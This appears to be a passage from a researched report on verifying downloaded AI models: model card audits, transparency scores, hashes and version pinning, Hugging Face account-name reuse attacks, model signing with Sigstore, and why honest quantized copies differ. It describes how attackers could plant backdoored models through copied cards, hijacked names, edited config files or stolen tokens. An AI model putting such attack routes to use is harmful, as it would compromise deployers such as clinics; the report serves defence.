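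The audit also shows that a filled-in dataset field may reveal little. Nine of the 26 models had this field filled in. Six of those nine were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests, and five of the six listed only the data from this later training. Xu and colleagues found the original data for four of the five by following the parent field back one to three steps. The fifth, an IBM Granite model, is listed as its own parent.

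These are well-known models from established publishers, and few of the millions of other models on Hugging Face will have a technical paper to link to.

### Scoring the companies

Gaps in the original developer's documentation affect everyone who builds on its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main model and how people use it. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

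The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall is due to a harder test, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the questions and set a higher standard for several of them. But some companies also became less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

Developers of downloadable models scored above average as a group, largely because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Someone who fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen cannot list training data that Alibaba hasn't disclosed.

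The results also depend heavily on the checklist. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80% in the same month that Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. Mamirov and colleagues allocate 45% of their marks to safety tests and severe risks and 15% to data, whereas about a third of the questions in the Stanford index concern the data, labour and computing power that went into the model. A deployer who sees a high transparency score should ask which questions it covers.

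### A complete card can be false

None of these scores measures whether a card is true. Xu and colleagues state that their score measures how much a publisher discloses, not what the publisher did, which an auditor could establish only with other evidence, such as the organisation's internal records. Seven of the 13 companies in the Stanford index supplied their own reports, and these companies tended to score higher. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards, unlike scientific papers, aren't peer reviewed.

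A dishonest publisher can therefore fill in every field, most easily by copying someone else's card. If an attacker downloaded Granite, added a backdoor and uploaded the result as a quantized version with IBM's text and links intact, it would score as well for completeness as an honest copy. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, 269 models shared the highest score, and many of them were quantized or redistributed versions of well-known models. Most of these are presumably honest, but a reader couldn't use the score to identify any that weren't.

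Accepting only models with complete cards could make a deployer worse off if attackers complete their cards more often than honest publishers do. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 models, 10 contain a backdoor. If 396 of the 990 honest models (40%) and eight of the 10 backdoored ones have complete cards, the deployer chooses from 404 models, and the chance of picking a backdoored one at random rises from 1% to about 2%. Nobody knows the real proportions, but an attacker who wants a model to spread has a reason to make it look respectable.

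It isn't clear how well that works. Liang and colleagues ran a trial with 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a card of about 600 words for each model, taking an average of 40 minutes per card. The team then looked at downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models.

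Weekly downloads rose by 29% in a batch of 16 models, with no clear change in the comparison group. They rose by 2.2% in the other batch, of 26 models, and by 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within both three-week periods. With so few models, the trial is weak evidence that a better card brings more users to a publisher, whether honest or dishonest.

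### Why an unverified card is still useful

A model card that names a parent model gives outsiders a specific claim to test. If a publisher names Granite 3.1 as the parent, anyone with both sets of weights can look for signs that this is false, using methods that a later section describes. Without a named parent, a tester has to guess which of thousands of models to compare the new model with.

Publishing a claim also creates some accountability. Hugging Face keeps old versions of a model's card and files, so a deployer can note exactly which statement it relied on. The deployer should also save a copy in case the publisher deletes the repository. A buyer can write the card's main claims into a contract. These measures work best with a company that has customers and a reputation to lose, since an anonymous account can disappear and return under another name.

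Omissions are also easier to spot in an honest publisher's cards. The card for the first OLMo model lists Dolma, the text collection used in its main round of training, but the cards for later OLMo models list only data from the stages after that. A reader who compares them can see what is missing and look for it in the parent models' documentation.

### What a missing field means

A blank field is weak evidence of dishonesty. The publisher may have put the information in a linked paper, or under a heading the software didn't recognise. A quantized copy may have no new training data to list. Someone who fine-tunes a model often can't find out what its first developer trained it on. A missing safety section doesn't prove that nobody ran safety tests, but the deployer has no results to rely on and will have to run its own.

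Omitting the parent model's name from a model card is harder to excuse than omitting the list of datasets. A publisher who fine-tuned a model had to load the parent's weights, so it nearly always knows the parent's name and could easily add it. It may have left out the datasets because it has a duty to protect personal data or is worried about lawsuits. If the law requires a public summary of the training data and there isn't one, the deployer has a compliance problem as well as missing information.

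A deployer who finds a blank in a model card should read the linked documents, checking that they describe the right version, and then the parent model's card. If the answer isn't there, the deployer can ask the publisher. A clinic that asks a consultancy which model it started from should get a reply within days. If no reply comes, the clinic should treat the model's ancestry as unknown, however good the rest of the card is.

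## What do file hashes, pinned versions and signatures guarantee?

A deployer can rarely check a model card's account of how a model was trained, but it can check whether it has the files the publisher released. The methods range from comparing one hash to verifying a signature in a public log. All of them require the deployer to already know something, such as the correct hash or the right signer.

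### File hashes and commits

A hash identifies a file by its contents, whatever its name. Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, identifies every model it hosts by its SHA-256 hash, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. After Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, users uploaded some of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Anyone with a list of Civitai's hashes could still recognise an exact copy.

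A deployer learns less from a hash mismatch than from a match. A mismatch shows that the file differs from the expected one, but not whether the difference is harmless, because even saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

Hugging Face stores models in repositories that run on Git, a version-tracking program, according to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*. Git identifies each commit, or snapshot of the repository, by a 40-character hash computed from the list of files and their hashes, the author, the date and the previous commit. Git handles very large files poorly, so the repository contains a small stand-in for each weights file, with that file's SHA-256 hash and size. Changing one weight therefore changes the file's hash, the stand-in and the commit hash.

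The rewritten card for ReferralSum, the invented consultancy's model, gives the parent's commit as 7c41e09, the usual short form. Only about 268 million codes of that length exist, so an ordinary computer could take just minutes to produce a different commit with the same first seven characters. A deployer should therefore record all 40 characters.

Even the full identifier relies on SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have built two different files with the same hash. Nobody knows how to make a file with the same hash as an existing honest one, but a dishonest publisher could prepare a matching pair in advance, so the files' SHA-256 hashes are worth recording too.

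A program that requests a model by name alone gets whatever the publisher uploaded last. If the program also gives a commit identifier, it gets the snapshot with that identifier, which developers call pinning. If the publisher, or a thief with the publisher's password, uploads new files, a clinic that requests the model by name will run them after its next server restart, while a clinic that pinned the version it tested will still run that version. Labels such as "v1.0" are less dependable than commit identifiers because a publisher can move a label to another commit.

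Pinning also means missing repairs. Somebody at the clinic has to follow the publisher's announcements and test each new version before switching to it.

A pinned version may have been bad from the start. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a recorded hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, not that they were the right bytes. If an attacker replaced the weights on Monday and the clinic pinned them on Tuesday, the clinic will keep running the attacker's version. Copying the expected hash from the download page doesn't help much, because anyone who can replace the file can probably edit the page. The clinic should get the hash from a separate source, such as its contract with the consultancy.

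### When an account name changes hands

Hugging Face has let anyone register the name of a deleted account. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

In the simpler case, a publisher deletes its account, and every program that loads its models by name stops working. A stranger then registers the account name and uploads a model under the old model name, so the programs start working again but load the stranger's files.

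The attack is harder to notice if the publisher first transferred its models to another account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working even after the publisher deletes the old account. But if a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model under the same model name, those programs receive the stranger's model instead. Because the programs never stopped working, their owners have had no reason to check them.

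Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed some models as verified for deployment although their publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect to their own server. Some file formats can run code when a program loads them, as a later section explains. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the isolated environment it ran in. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that load models by names a stranger could register.

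The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. That protects Vertex AI's customers but not people who download directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano discussed the problem with Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Deployers should assume the risk remains unless Hugging Face tells them otherwise.

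GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, permanently retires the old names of some public container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) when their owner renames the account. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, this applies to images with more than 5,000 downloads. A hub could do the same for popular models.

If a request is pinned to the original commit identifier, an attacker can copy the model's name but cannot create a different set of files with that identifier, so the request returns an error instead of the attacker's files.

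| Event on the hub | Deployer asks by name | Deployer asks by name and full commit | Deployer keeps its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher uploads a new version | Gets the new version | Gets the tested version | Has the tested version |
| Publisher deletes the account | Gets an error | Gets an error | Has the tested version |
| Stranger registers the deleted name and uploads a model | Gets the stranger's model | Gets an error | Has the tested version |

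Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning model versions in general and keeping a private copy for sensitive uses. They also suggest searching a company's own code for model names, including in default settings and comments, where people often overlook them. An employee or intruder could alter a private copy, so the deployer should store the hashes elsewhere and check the copy against them.

### Signed commits

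Hashes and pinning don't show who made the files. Git lets people enter any name and email address as the author of a commit, so they can impersonate someone else. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* uses Elon Musk as an example. To show that a commit is theirs, publishers can sign it with GPG, an encryption program, and add their public key to their Hugging Face profile. Hugging Face then marks the commit as verified.

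Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models on the hub used commit signing. Inconvenience is probably part of the reason, because a publisher has to keep a private key secret for years and replace it if it leaks. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main source of Python software, had similarly few signatures of this kind and couldn't verify many of them. It stopped accepting them in 2023.

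Outsiders have also had trouble checking signatures themselves. In a forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked Hugging Face where to find other people's public keys and learned that the site had no way to look them up at the time. The user's own checks sometimes disagreed with the site's badges because some keys were unavailable. A deployer who can see only the badge has to trust the hub, and an intruder who controlled the hub could presumably change both the badge and the files.

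### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool that signs a whole model at once. Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked on it together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the file format, which works with several kinds of key. The recommended method uses Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that spares publishers from looking after a long-term key. It works like this:

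1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms the login.
4. The tool creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the publisher's account. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
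5. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which the publisher never needs again.
6. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to its transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not silently change, and returns a proof that they are there.
7. The publisher uploads the model together with a small signature file, which contains the manifest, the signature, the certificate and the proof.
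8. The downloader runs the tool on their copy. It hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest, then checks the signature, the proof and whether the certificate names the signer that the downloader expects.

For ReferralSum, the manifest might contain these lines, with the hashes shortened:

```
README.md              5d0c...e1
config.json            9b1e...47
tokenizer.json         40ac...9f
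weights-1.safetensors  e27d...03
weights-2.safetensors  1f88...ba
```

Suppose an intruder at the hub edits config.json to add an architectural backdoor, which needs no change to the weights. The file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder corrects the manifest, the signature no longer matches. If the intruder then signs the new manifest, the certificate names the intruder's account instead of the consultancy's. To get past the clinic's check, the intruder has to log in as the consultancy or convince the clinic to expect a different signer.

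A single signature on the whole manifest is safer than a signature on each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration file, and both would pass verification. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, points out that a downloader can still use the manifest to check only the files it needs. The manifest above also includes README.md, the model card, so any change to the card after signing would fail verification.

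Because the certificate expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds the private key a week later can't use it to make new signatures that pass the check. But most people verify a model long after its certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the publisher signed within those ten minutes. This evidence comes from the log or a separate timestamp service.

### What the public log adds

Verifying the log's proof doesn't require downloading the log. Suppose it has eight entries and the consultancy's is the fifth. The log hashes each entry to get H1 to H8, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. For example, H56 = H(H5 || H6), where || means placing one after the other. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left:

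```
                     root
                /            \
          H1234                H5678
         /     \              /     \
      H12       H34        H56       H78
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The proof for the fifth entry consists of three hashes: H6, H78 and H1234. The clinic's software already has the entry itself, so it can calculate the rest:

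- H5 = H(the consultancy's entry)
- H56 = H(H5 || H6)
- H5678 = H(H56 || H78)
- root = H(H1234 || H5678)

If the computed hash matches the root that the log's operator has signed, the entry is in the log. Nobody could find three false hashes that lead to the same root without breaking the hash function. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs 20 hashes and a log with a billion needs 30.

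Sigstore logs signatures without checking the models themselves, so a signature on a backdoored model gets the same proof as any other. The log is useful because publishers can search it for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who signs a new model in the company's name, which leaves a public record. That record helps only if somebody at the company checks the log, which a two-person consultancy may never do.

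The log also makes it harder to give one customer a special version of a model. Someone who could sign as the publisher might try to send a tampered copy to one hospital and the normal one to everybody else, but the hospital's copy would pass the check only if its signature were in the public log, where the publisher could find it. The log's operator could still show different people different roots, so independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

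### The cost of signing a large model

Almost all the time goes on hashing. The usual method reads a file from start to finish, which is slow for a file of hundreds of gigabytes. The OpenSSF tool can instead break the file into chunks C1 to Cn, of 1 gigabyte each by default, hash several at once, and then hash the list of results:

H(H(C1) || ... || H(Cn))

For a file of 1,000 gigabytes, the last step covers 1,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 32 kilobytes, which takes almost no time. The result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so it can't be compared directly with an ordinary hash on a download page. The publisher and downloader have to use the same method and chunk size for their results to match.

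Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the tool on a powerful machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Size of repository | Time to hash | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Gemma 7B | 48 GB | 1.73 s | 2.23 s |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 262 GB | 157 s | 158 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

The largest model took about 32 minutes. Signing added roughly half a second per model, mostly to contact the log, so it barely affects the time in the last row.

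The figures for the small models understate how long hashing can take. Mixtral took about 17 times as long per gigabyte as Gemma because it didn't fit in the machine's memory and the tool had to read it from disk. Someone hashing a model from disk should expect a rate closer to Mixtral's, but even at that rate an 8B model would take less than half a minute on similar hardware. Hashing is also quick compared with other steps. On the same machine, saving a 1-terabyte file took 69 minutes and hashing it took 13.

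To verify a model, the downloader must hash all the files again, after which the remaining checks take about 6 milliseconds. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it, since someone could alter the files in between. Verifying the clinic's 8B model again causes only a short delay. A company that restarts Llama 3.1 405B several times a day may not want to wait half an hour each time, and might check its stored copy on a schedule instead.

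### What a valid signature proves

A valid Sigstore signature proves that somebody who could log in to a particular account signed a list of these files at a particular time. A valid signature made with a long-term key proves that somebody with access to the key signed the list. In both cases, the files on the list haven't changed since it was signed.

A signature doesn't prove that the files are the ones training produced. Someone inside the company could have altered them before they were signed, so CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again on publication. Google (2025) claims that signing at every stage lets each user trust the model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An attack on the training run, such as the interference reported at ByteDance, would leave the signature valid.

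Signing doesn't prove anything about the model's training data or behaviour. CoSAI states that it doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A later section covers other methods for checking training data.

Publishers can sign statements as well as files. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of statement: those that give a model's hash, those that describe the process and inputs its maker used to produce it, and those that report some other property, such as a test score. A signed statement tied to the model file by the file's hash is called an attestation. CoSAI wants the deployer to decide whether it trusts the signer, then check the signature, before believing the statement. If the statement turns out to be false, the deployer should trust that signer less.

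A signer can be honestly mistaken, as the consultancy was about ReferralSum's parent. If it had signed an attestation naming Granite, the signature would have helped mainly after the mistake was discovered, because the consultancy couldn't easily have denied making the statement and the clinic could have shown exactly which files it covered.

The signer may also be someone other than the model's developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed Models" badge. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue, so the signature shows that NVIDIA released those files. A deployer who wants to know whether the files are identical to Meta's needs hashes or a signature from Meta. If NVIDIA had converted the model, its files wouldn't match Meta's, a problem the next section discusses.

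### Knowing which signer to expect

Anyone with an account at an approved login provider can get a valid Sigstore signature. If the clinic checks only that ReferralSum has a valid signature, an attacker can replace the model and sign the replacement from a free email account. The OpenSSF tool's Sigstore check therefore requires the downloader to enter the signer's expected account and login provider.

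IBM publishes the details downloaders need to check the signatures on its Granite models. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists the expected account, granite.preview@ibm.com, and the expected login service, which is IBM's own. From Granite 5.0 onwards, IBM uses a certificate from DigiCert. DigiCert issues certificates to many organisations, so a certificate traceable to it is weak evidence that IBM signed the model. Downloaders also have to check that the fingerprints (hashes) of the certificates displayed by the tool match the three that IBM lists.

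This information should come from somewhere an attacker who controls the repository can't edit. IBM publishes its instructions on its own website and its models on Hugging Face. Someone who took over IBM's Hugging Face account could rewrite the model card to name a different signer, but a deployer who had read IBM's website would notice. In NVIDIA's instructions, the model, its signature and the certificate for checking it all come from NVIDIA's own download service, so an intruder with full control of that service might replace all three. A customer can reduce the risk by saving the certificate from the first download and asking NVIDIA about any change.

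Small publishers often have no separate page for this, and signing tools don't solve the problem. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, argues that newer signing tools no longer provide a way to distribute public keys, which the older PGP system was at least designed to do, though with continual trouble. With Sigstore, users need to know which account to expect instead of which key. An email address is easier to put in a contract than a key, but the clinic still has to get it from the consultancy.

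Even a correct repository name may later belong to someone else. npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, lets a developer authorise a particular GitHub repository to publish a package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that npm identified the repository by name and ignored its permanent numeric ID. If the developer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often register the old name and publish a new version of the package with a valid attestation naming the stranger's repository. Security researchers counted more than 1,500 packages at risk.

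GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix in October 2026 that ties new authorisations to the permanent identity after their first use. GitHub did not say in its announcement whether older authorisations have the same protection. The same kind of attack might work against a model's signer if a company let its web domain lapse, since the domain's next owner could recreate the company's email addresses and perhaps log in with them.

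### When someone steals the publisher's login

An attacker who can log in as the publisher can also sign files as the publisher. This is easier when signing and uploading use the same login.

Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, experimented with signing every model automatically during upload. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the hub confirms the uploader's identity, so publishers don't have to do anything extra. This would probably get far more models signed than asking each publisher to run a tool. But a thief with a publisher's upload credentials might also be able to get a model signed. IBM, by contrast, signed its models through its own login service, so a thief with one of the leaked Hugging Face tokens could have uploaded a fake Granite model but not signed it as IBM.

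Ordinary software has the same problem. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when a registry signs whatever people upload, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Attestations about how a release was built are more informative. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package. The first versions came from the project's own automated release process and had valid attestations, while later ones, which the attackers uploaded with a leaked token, had none.

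A user who required valid attestations would have rejected the later releases and installed the earlier ones. After the damage was done, the difference helped investigators work out how the attackers had published each release.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates should at least stop a thief from signing for long with one stolen token. A flaw in Sigstore broke this protection until late November 2026, as Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains. It concerned Ed25519, a common signature scheme in which a signature has two parts, R and S, and the verifier checks that

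S·B = R + k·A

Here A is the signer's public key, B is a fixed public value, and k is a number computed by hashing the message together with R and A. Sigstore accepted a value of A that behaves like zero. k·A is then always zero, so the equation no longer depends on the message and one signature is valid for every message.

An attacker with a stolen token could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the signature within the ten minutes, and then attach them to new files indefinitely. Chainguard, a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. OpenSSF's tool is built on Sigstore's Python software, which needed one of these fixes, so deployers should update it before relying on its results.

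The thief's new upload doesn't affect a deployer who pinned an earlier, genuine version, even if the thief can produce valid signatures. Pinning and signatures work well together because the signature helps the deployer choose the right files initially, and the pin prevents anyone from changing them later without the deployer's agreement.

### Who signs models now

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. They carry a "Signed" badge, and customers can verify the signatures with OpenSSF's tool. IBM signed every version of Granite 4.0 it put on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. IBM also has instructions for Granite 5.0, but still calls signing an experimental feature that may change.

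These are large companies with security teams. It is less clear how common signing is among the millions of other models on Hugging Face. The figure of under 2% is at least two years old and covers signed commits. There seems to be no comparable count for OpenSSF signatures. The tool's developers designed it so that hubs could build it in, and named Hugging Face and Kaggle as examples. In July 2025, OpenSSF described the work with Kaggle as an experiment.

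Software registries have automated more of this. Nesbitt reports that since July 2025 npm has created attestations by default for packages published through its newer method from supported services, and a widely used publishing tool for PyPI does much the same. The improvement came from changing the default, so developers no longer had to remember an extra step. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, want model signatures checked at upload, before deployment and before anyone uses the model to train another.

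For now, IBM's and NVIDIA's instructions require customers to run a separate command to verify a model's signature. A company that never runs the command is no safer with a signed model than with an unsigned one.

If a model has no signature, the deployer can ask the publisher for one. Signing an 8B model takes a few minutes at most, including installing the tool, and a consultancy that wants a hospital's business should be willing to do it. If it refuses, the hospital can ask for a list of SHA-256 hashes by email or in the contract, which proves nearly as much for a single release. An anonymous publisher may not reply, and even a signature from one would only link its models to the same unknown account. Without a reply, the hospital can still pin the files and keep its own copy, but it will have no evidence that it downloaded the right files in the first place.

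## Do the guarantees survive when a model is converted or compressed?

Suppose the consultancy signs ReferralSum's 16-bit weights, and a volunteer converts them into a 4-bit copy that the clinic runs on a laptop. The copy is a different file, so its hash won't match any hash on the consultancy's signed list, whether or not the volunteer converted the weights honestly.

Many people are in the clinic's position. Quantized language models often come as GGUF files, a format that stores a whole model in one file for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. *EvoCache* (2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models, 61 had copies from at least two independent publishers. One repackager, lmstudio-community, is among the most downloaded developers on the site, according to Longpre and colleagues.

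Comparing copies from different publishers doesn't help much. *EvoCache* found 738 cases in which several publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, and in 724 of them the publishers had no file in common. Most of these publishers are presumably honest. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigates why honest copies differ and whether an outsider can still check them against the original.

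### How quantization works

llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks. For each block it stores a scale, and for each weight a small whole number, or code. Multiplying the code by the scale gives back roughly the original weight. Some formats also store an offset for each block, as *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) explains.

The program looks for a scale that keeps the restored weights close to the originals. In this invented block of four weights, the codes can run from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits, and the program tries scales of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11. For each scale it adds up the squared errors:

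error = Σ (weight − scale × code)²

| Original weight | Code at scale 0.10 | Restored weight | Code at scale 0.11 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | −3 | −0.33 |
| 0.46 | 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.66 |
| Total error | | 0.0021 | | 0.0021 |

A scale of 0.09 gives a larger error, 0.0070, but the other two scales give the same error, so either would make an equally good copy. The stored numbers differ, though, so the two files would have different hashes.

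Many publishers also calibrate the conversion. They run the model on sample text and save a file, called an importance matrix, that records which weights matter most. The program then gives errors in those weights more influence on the choice of scale. If the last weight in the example counted ten times as much as the others, the error would stay at 0.0021 for a scale of 0.10 but rise to 0.0165 for 0.11, so the two scales would no longer tie.

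### Why honest copies differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a calculation can depend on when they round. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 and rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. Many processors can also do the whole calculation in one step and round once, which gives 0.0088. Programmers call this floating-point contraction. The compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions, decides which method to use.

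The difference is usually far too small to matter. But when two scales almost tie, it can change which one is chosen, and that may change the codes in that block.

Liu and Tsai converted the same Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux machine. Each machine produced the same file every time it repeated a conversion with the same build of llama.cpp. The two machines' files differed in three of the four formats. They matched in Q8_0, which doesn't use this search for a scale. With contraction switched off, they matched in all four.

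Switching contraction off had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 without contraction and 10.744 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Another developer had already found the cause and proposed the change to llama.cpp, but its maintainers had not adopted it by September 2026. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, a bug report from a telecoms standards body, describes another problem with contraction, in which output on Macs stopped matching bit for bit after Apple's compiler began using it by default.

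### What publishers record

Software developers can check that a finished program came from its published source code by having someone else rebuild it and compare the files. heise's *Debian 14* calls a package reproducible if the same source code, built in the same environment, gives a bit-identical result. In May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, began keeping new packages that fail this check out of the collection that becomes its next release, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026). Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, adds that there will be exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that over 98% of packages for the next release already passed.

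Liu and Tsai wanted to know how many quantized models allow the same check. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that had no GGUF weights. The remaining 198 came from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository, they checked whether an outsider could find four things:

- the full-precision weights that the publisher started from
- the conversion program and its version
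- the calibration file, if the publisher seemed to have used one
- the build environment, such as the compiler, the type of processor and the contraction setting

None of the 198 had all four.

| What an outsider could find | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights, there or in the named parent's repository, and any calibration file | 148 |
| The same, with the weights in the repository itself | 111 |
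| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or contraction setting used for the conversion | 0 |

The count is zero partly because GGUF has no standard field for the program's version or its build settings, so even a careful publisher would have to put them on the card. The figure of 148 is probably too high, because the parent named for a fine-tuned model holds the weights from before the fine-tuning. A publisher can also strip the calibration record from a file, in which case Liu and Tsai would have assumed that no calibration took place.

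If the publisher didn't record the conversion settings, an outsider can still try to reproduce a file by guessing them, converting the weights and comparing the results. A match is as convincing as if the publisher had recorded everything. If the files differ, the outsider can't tell whether the guess was wrong or somebody altered the copy. Liu and Tsai showed that guessing works for at least three of the 198 files, but they didn't try most of the others, so the true share is unknown. For 44 of the files, mostly in simple or custom formats, they hadn't established that the build environment makes any difference.

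### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing in practice, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. All were Qwen models converted by one publisher, bartowski, who provides the full-precision weights and calibration file, and names the llama.cpp release on the model card. Each repository supplied a Q4_K_M file, at roughly 4 bits per weight, and an 8-bit Q8_0 file. Liu and Tsai tried the rebuilds on x86 processors, found in most PCs and servers, and on arm64 processors, found in recent Macs.

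| Information used | Matches on x86 | Matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, published weights and calibration file | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe, with contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe lists the format of each tensor, which is one table of weights within the model. "Q4_K_M" is a mixture of formats, though the name suggests a single one, and for three of the four models bartowski had changed the standard mixture without mentioning it on the card. An outsider can read the recipe from the published file. On x86, the builds used for these three models already had contraction off, so only the recipe was missing.

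One file never matched, and the best of six attempts reproduced only 170 of its 339 tensors. It came from an older llama.cpp release that compiles differently depending on the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai may not have found the right machine, so the mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. The two other failures on arm64 involved blocks of zeros, which the two types of processor store with different but equivalent codes.

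Using the recipe also raised the number of matching tensors in an IBM Granite model from the same publisher, from 263 of 363 to all 363. But bartowski discloses more than most publishers, so the seven-out-of-eight result doesn't show how many files on the hub an outsider could rebuild.

Liu and Tsai compared the tensors and ignored the descriptive text at the start of each file, because llama.cpp writes details there such as the calibration file's location on the publisher's computer. These details can make the whole-file hashes of two models differ even when their tensors are identical. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found that one model in the official library of Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp, was also on Hugging Face under three unrelated names. Two of those copies had the same hash as Ollama's, and the third had identical tensors but a different hash.

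Quantization usually starts from a full-precision GGUF file converted from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion for one Qwen model and reproduced the publisher's file bit for bit, so an outsider could trace that file back to weights Qwen's developer had released.

Liu and Tsai were less successful at reproducing the calibration file. For one model, they ran the same text through the same release of llama.cpp and compared the result with the published importance matrix. The structure matched, but none of the 186 sets of importance values did. The typical difference was about 0.005%, and their own two machines also produced different values from each other. Calibration adds up a very large number of small values, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Liu and Tsai suspect that the publisher's setup added the values in a way they hadn't tried.

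That tiny difference changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors when the model was quantized again. Anyone who wants to rebuild a calibrated file therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file, not just the text it was made from.

### Linking a copy to the original

A repackager can sign a quantized copy, and CoSAI recommends that anyone who alters a model sign the result. The clinic would then have the consultancy's signature on the original and the volunteer's signature on the copy. Both could be valid even if the volunteer had added a backdoor during the conversion, because neither signature shows that the copy came from the original. Hugging Face links the copy to the original through the parent field, which the volunteer filled in.

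CoSAI describes a more advanced stage in which signatures form a chain, so that each model's signature refers to the models it came from. This would at least put the volunteer's claim on record, tied to exact files. Liu and Tsai want the claim to be testable as well. They propose that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion. For ReferralSum, it might look like this, with invented values:

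```
source weights    e27d...03, 1f88...ba
tokenizer         40ac...9f
chat template     6d19...c8
recipe            8c40...d5
calibration file  03be...71
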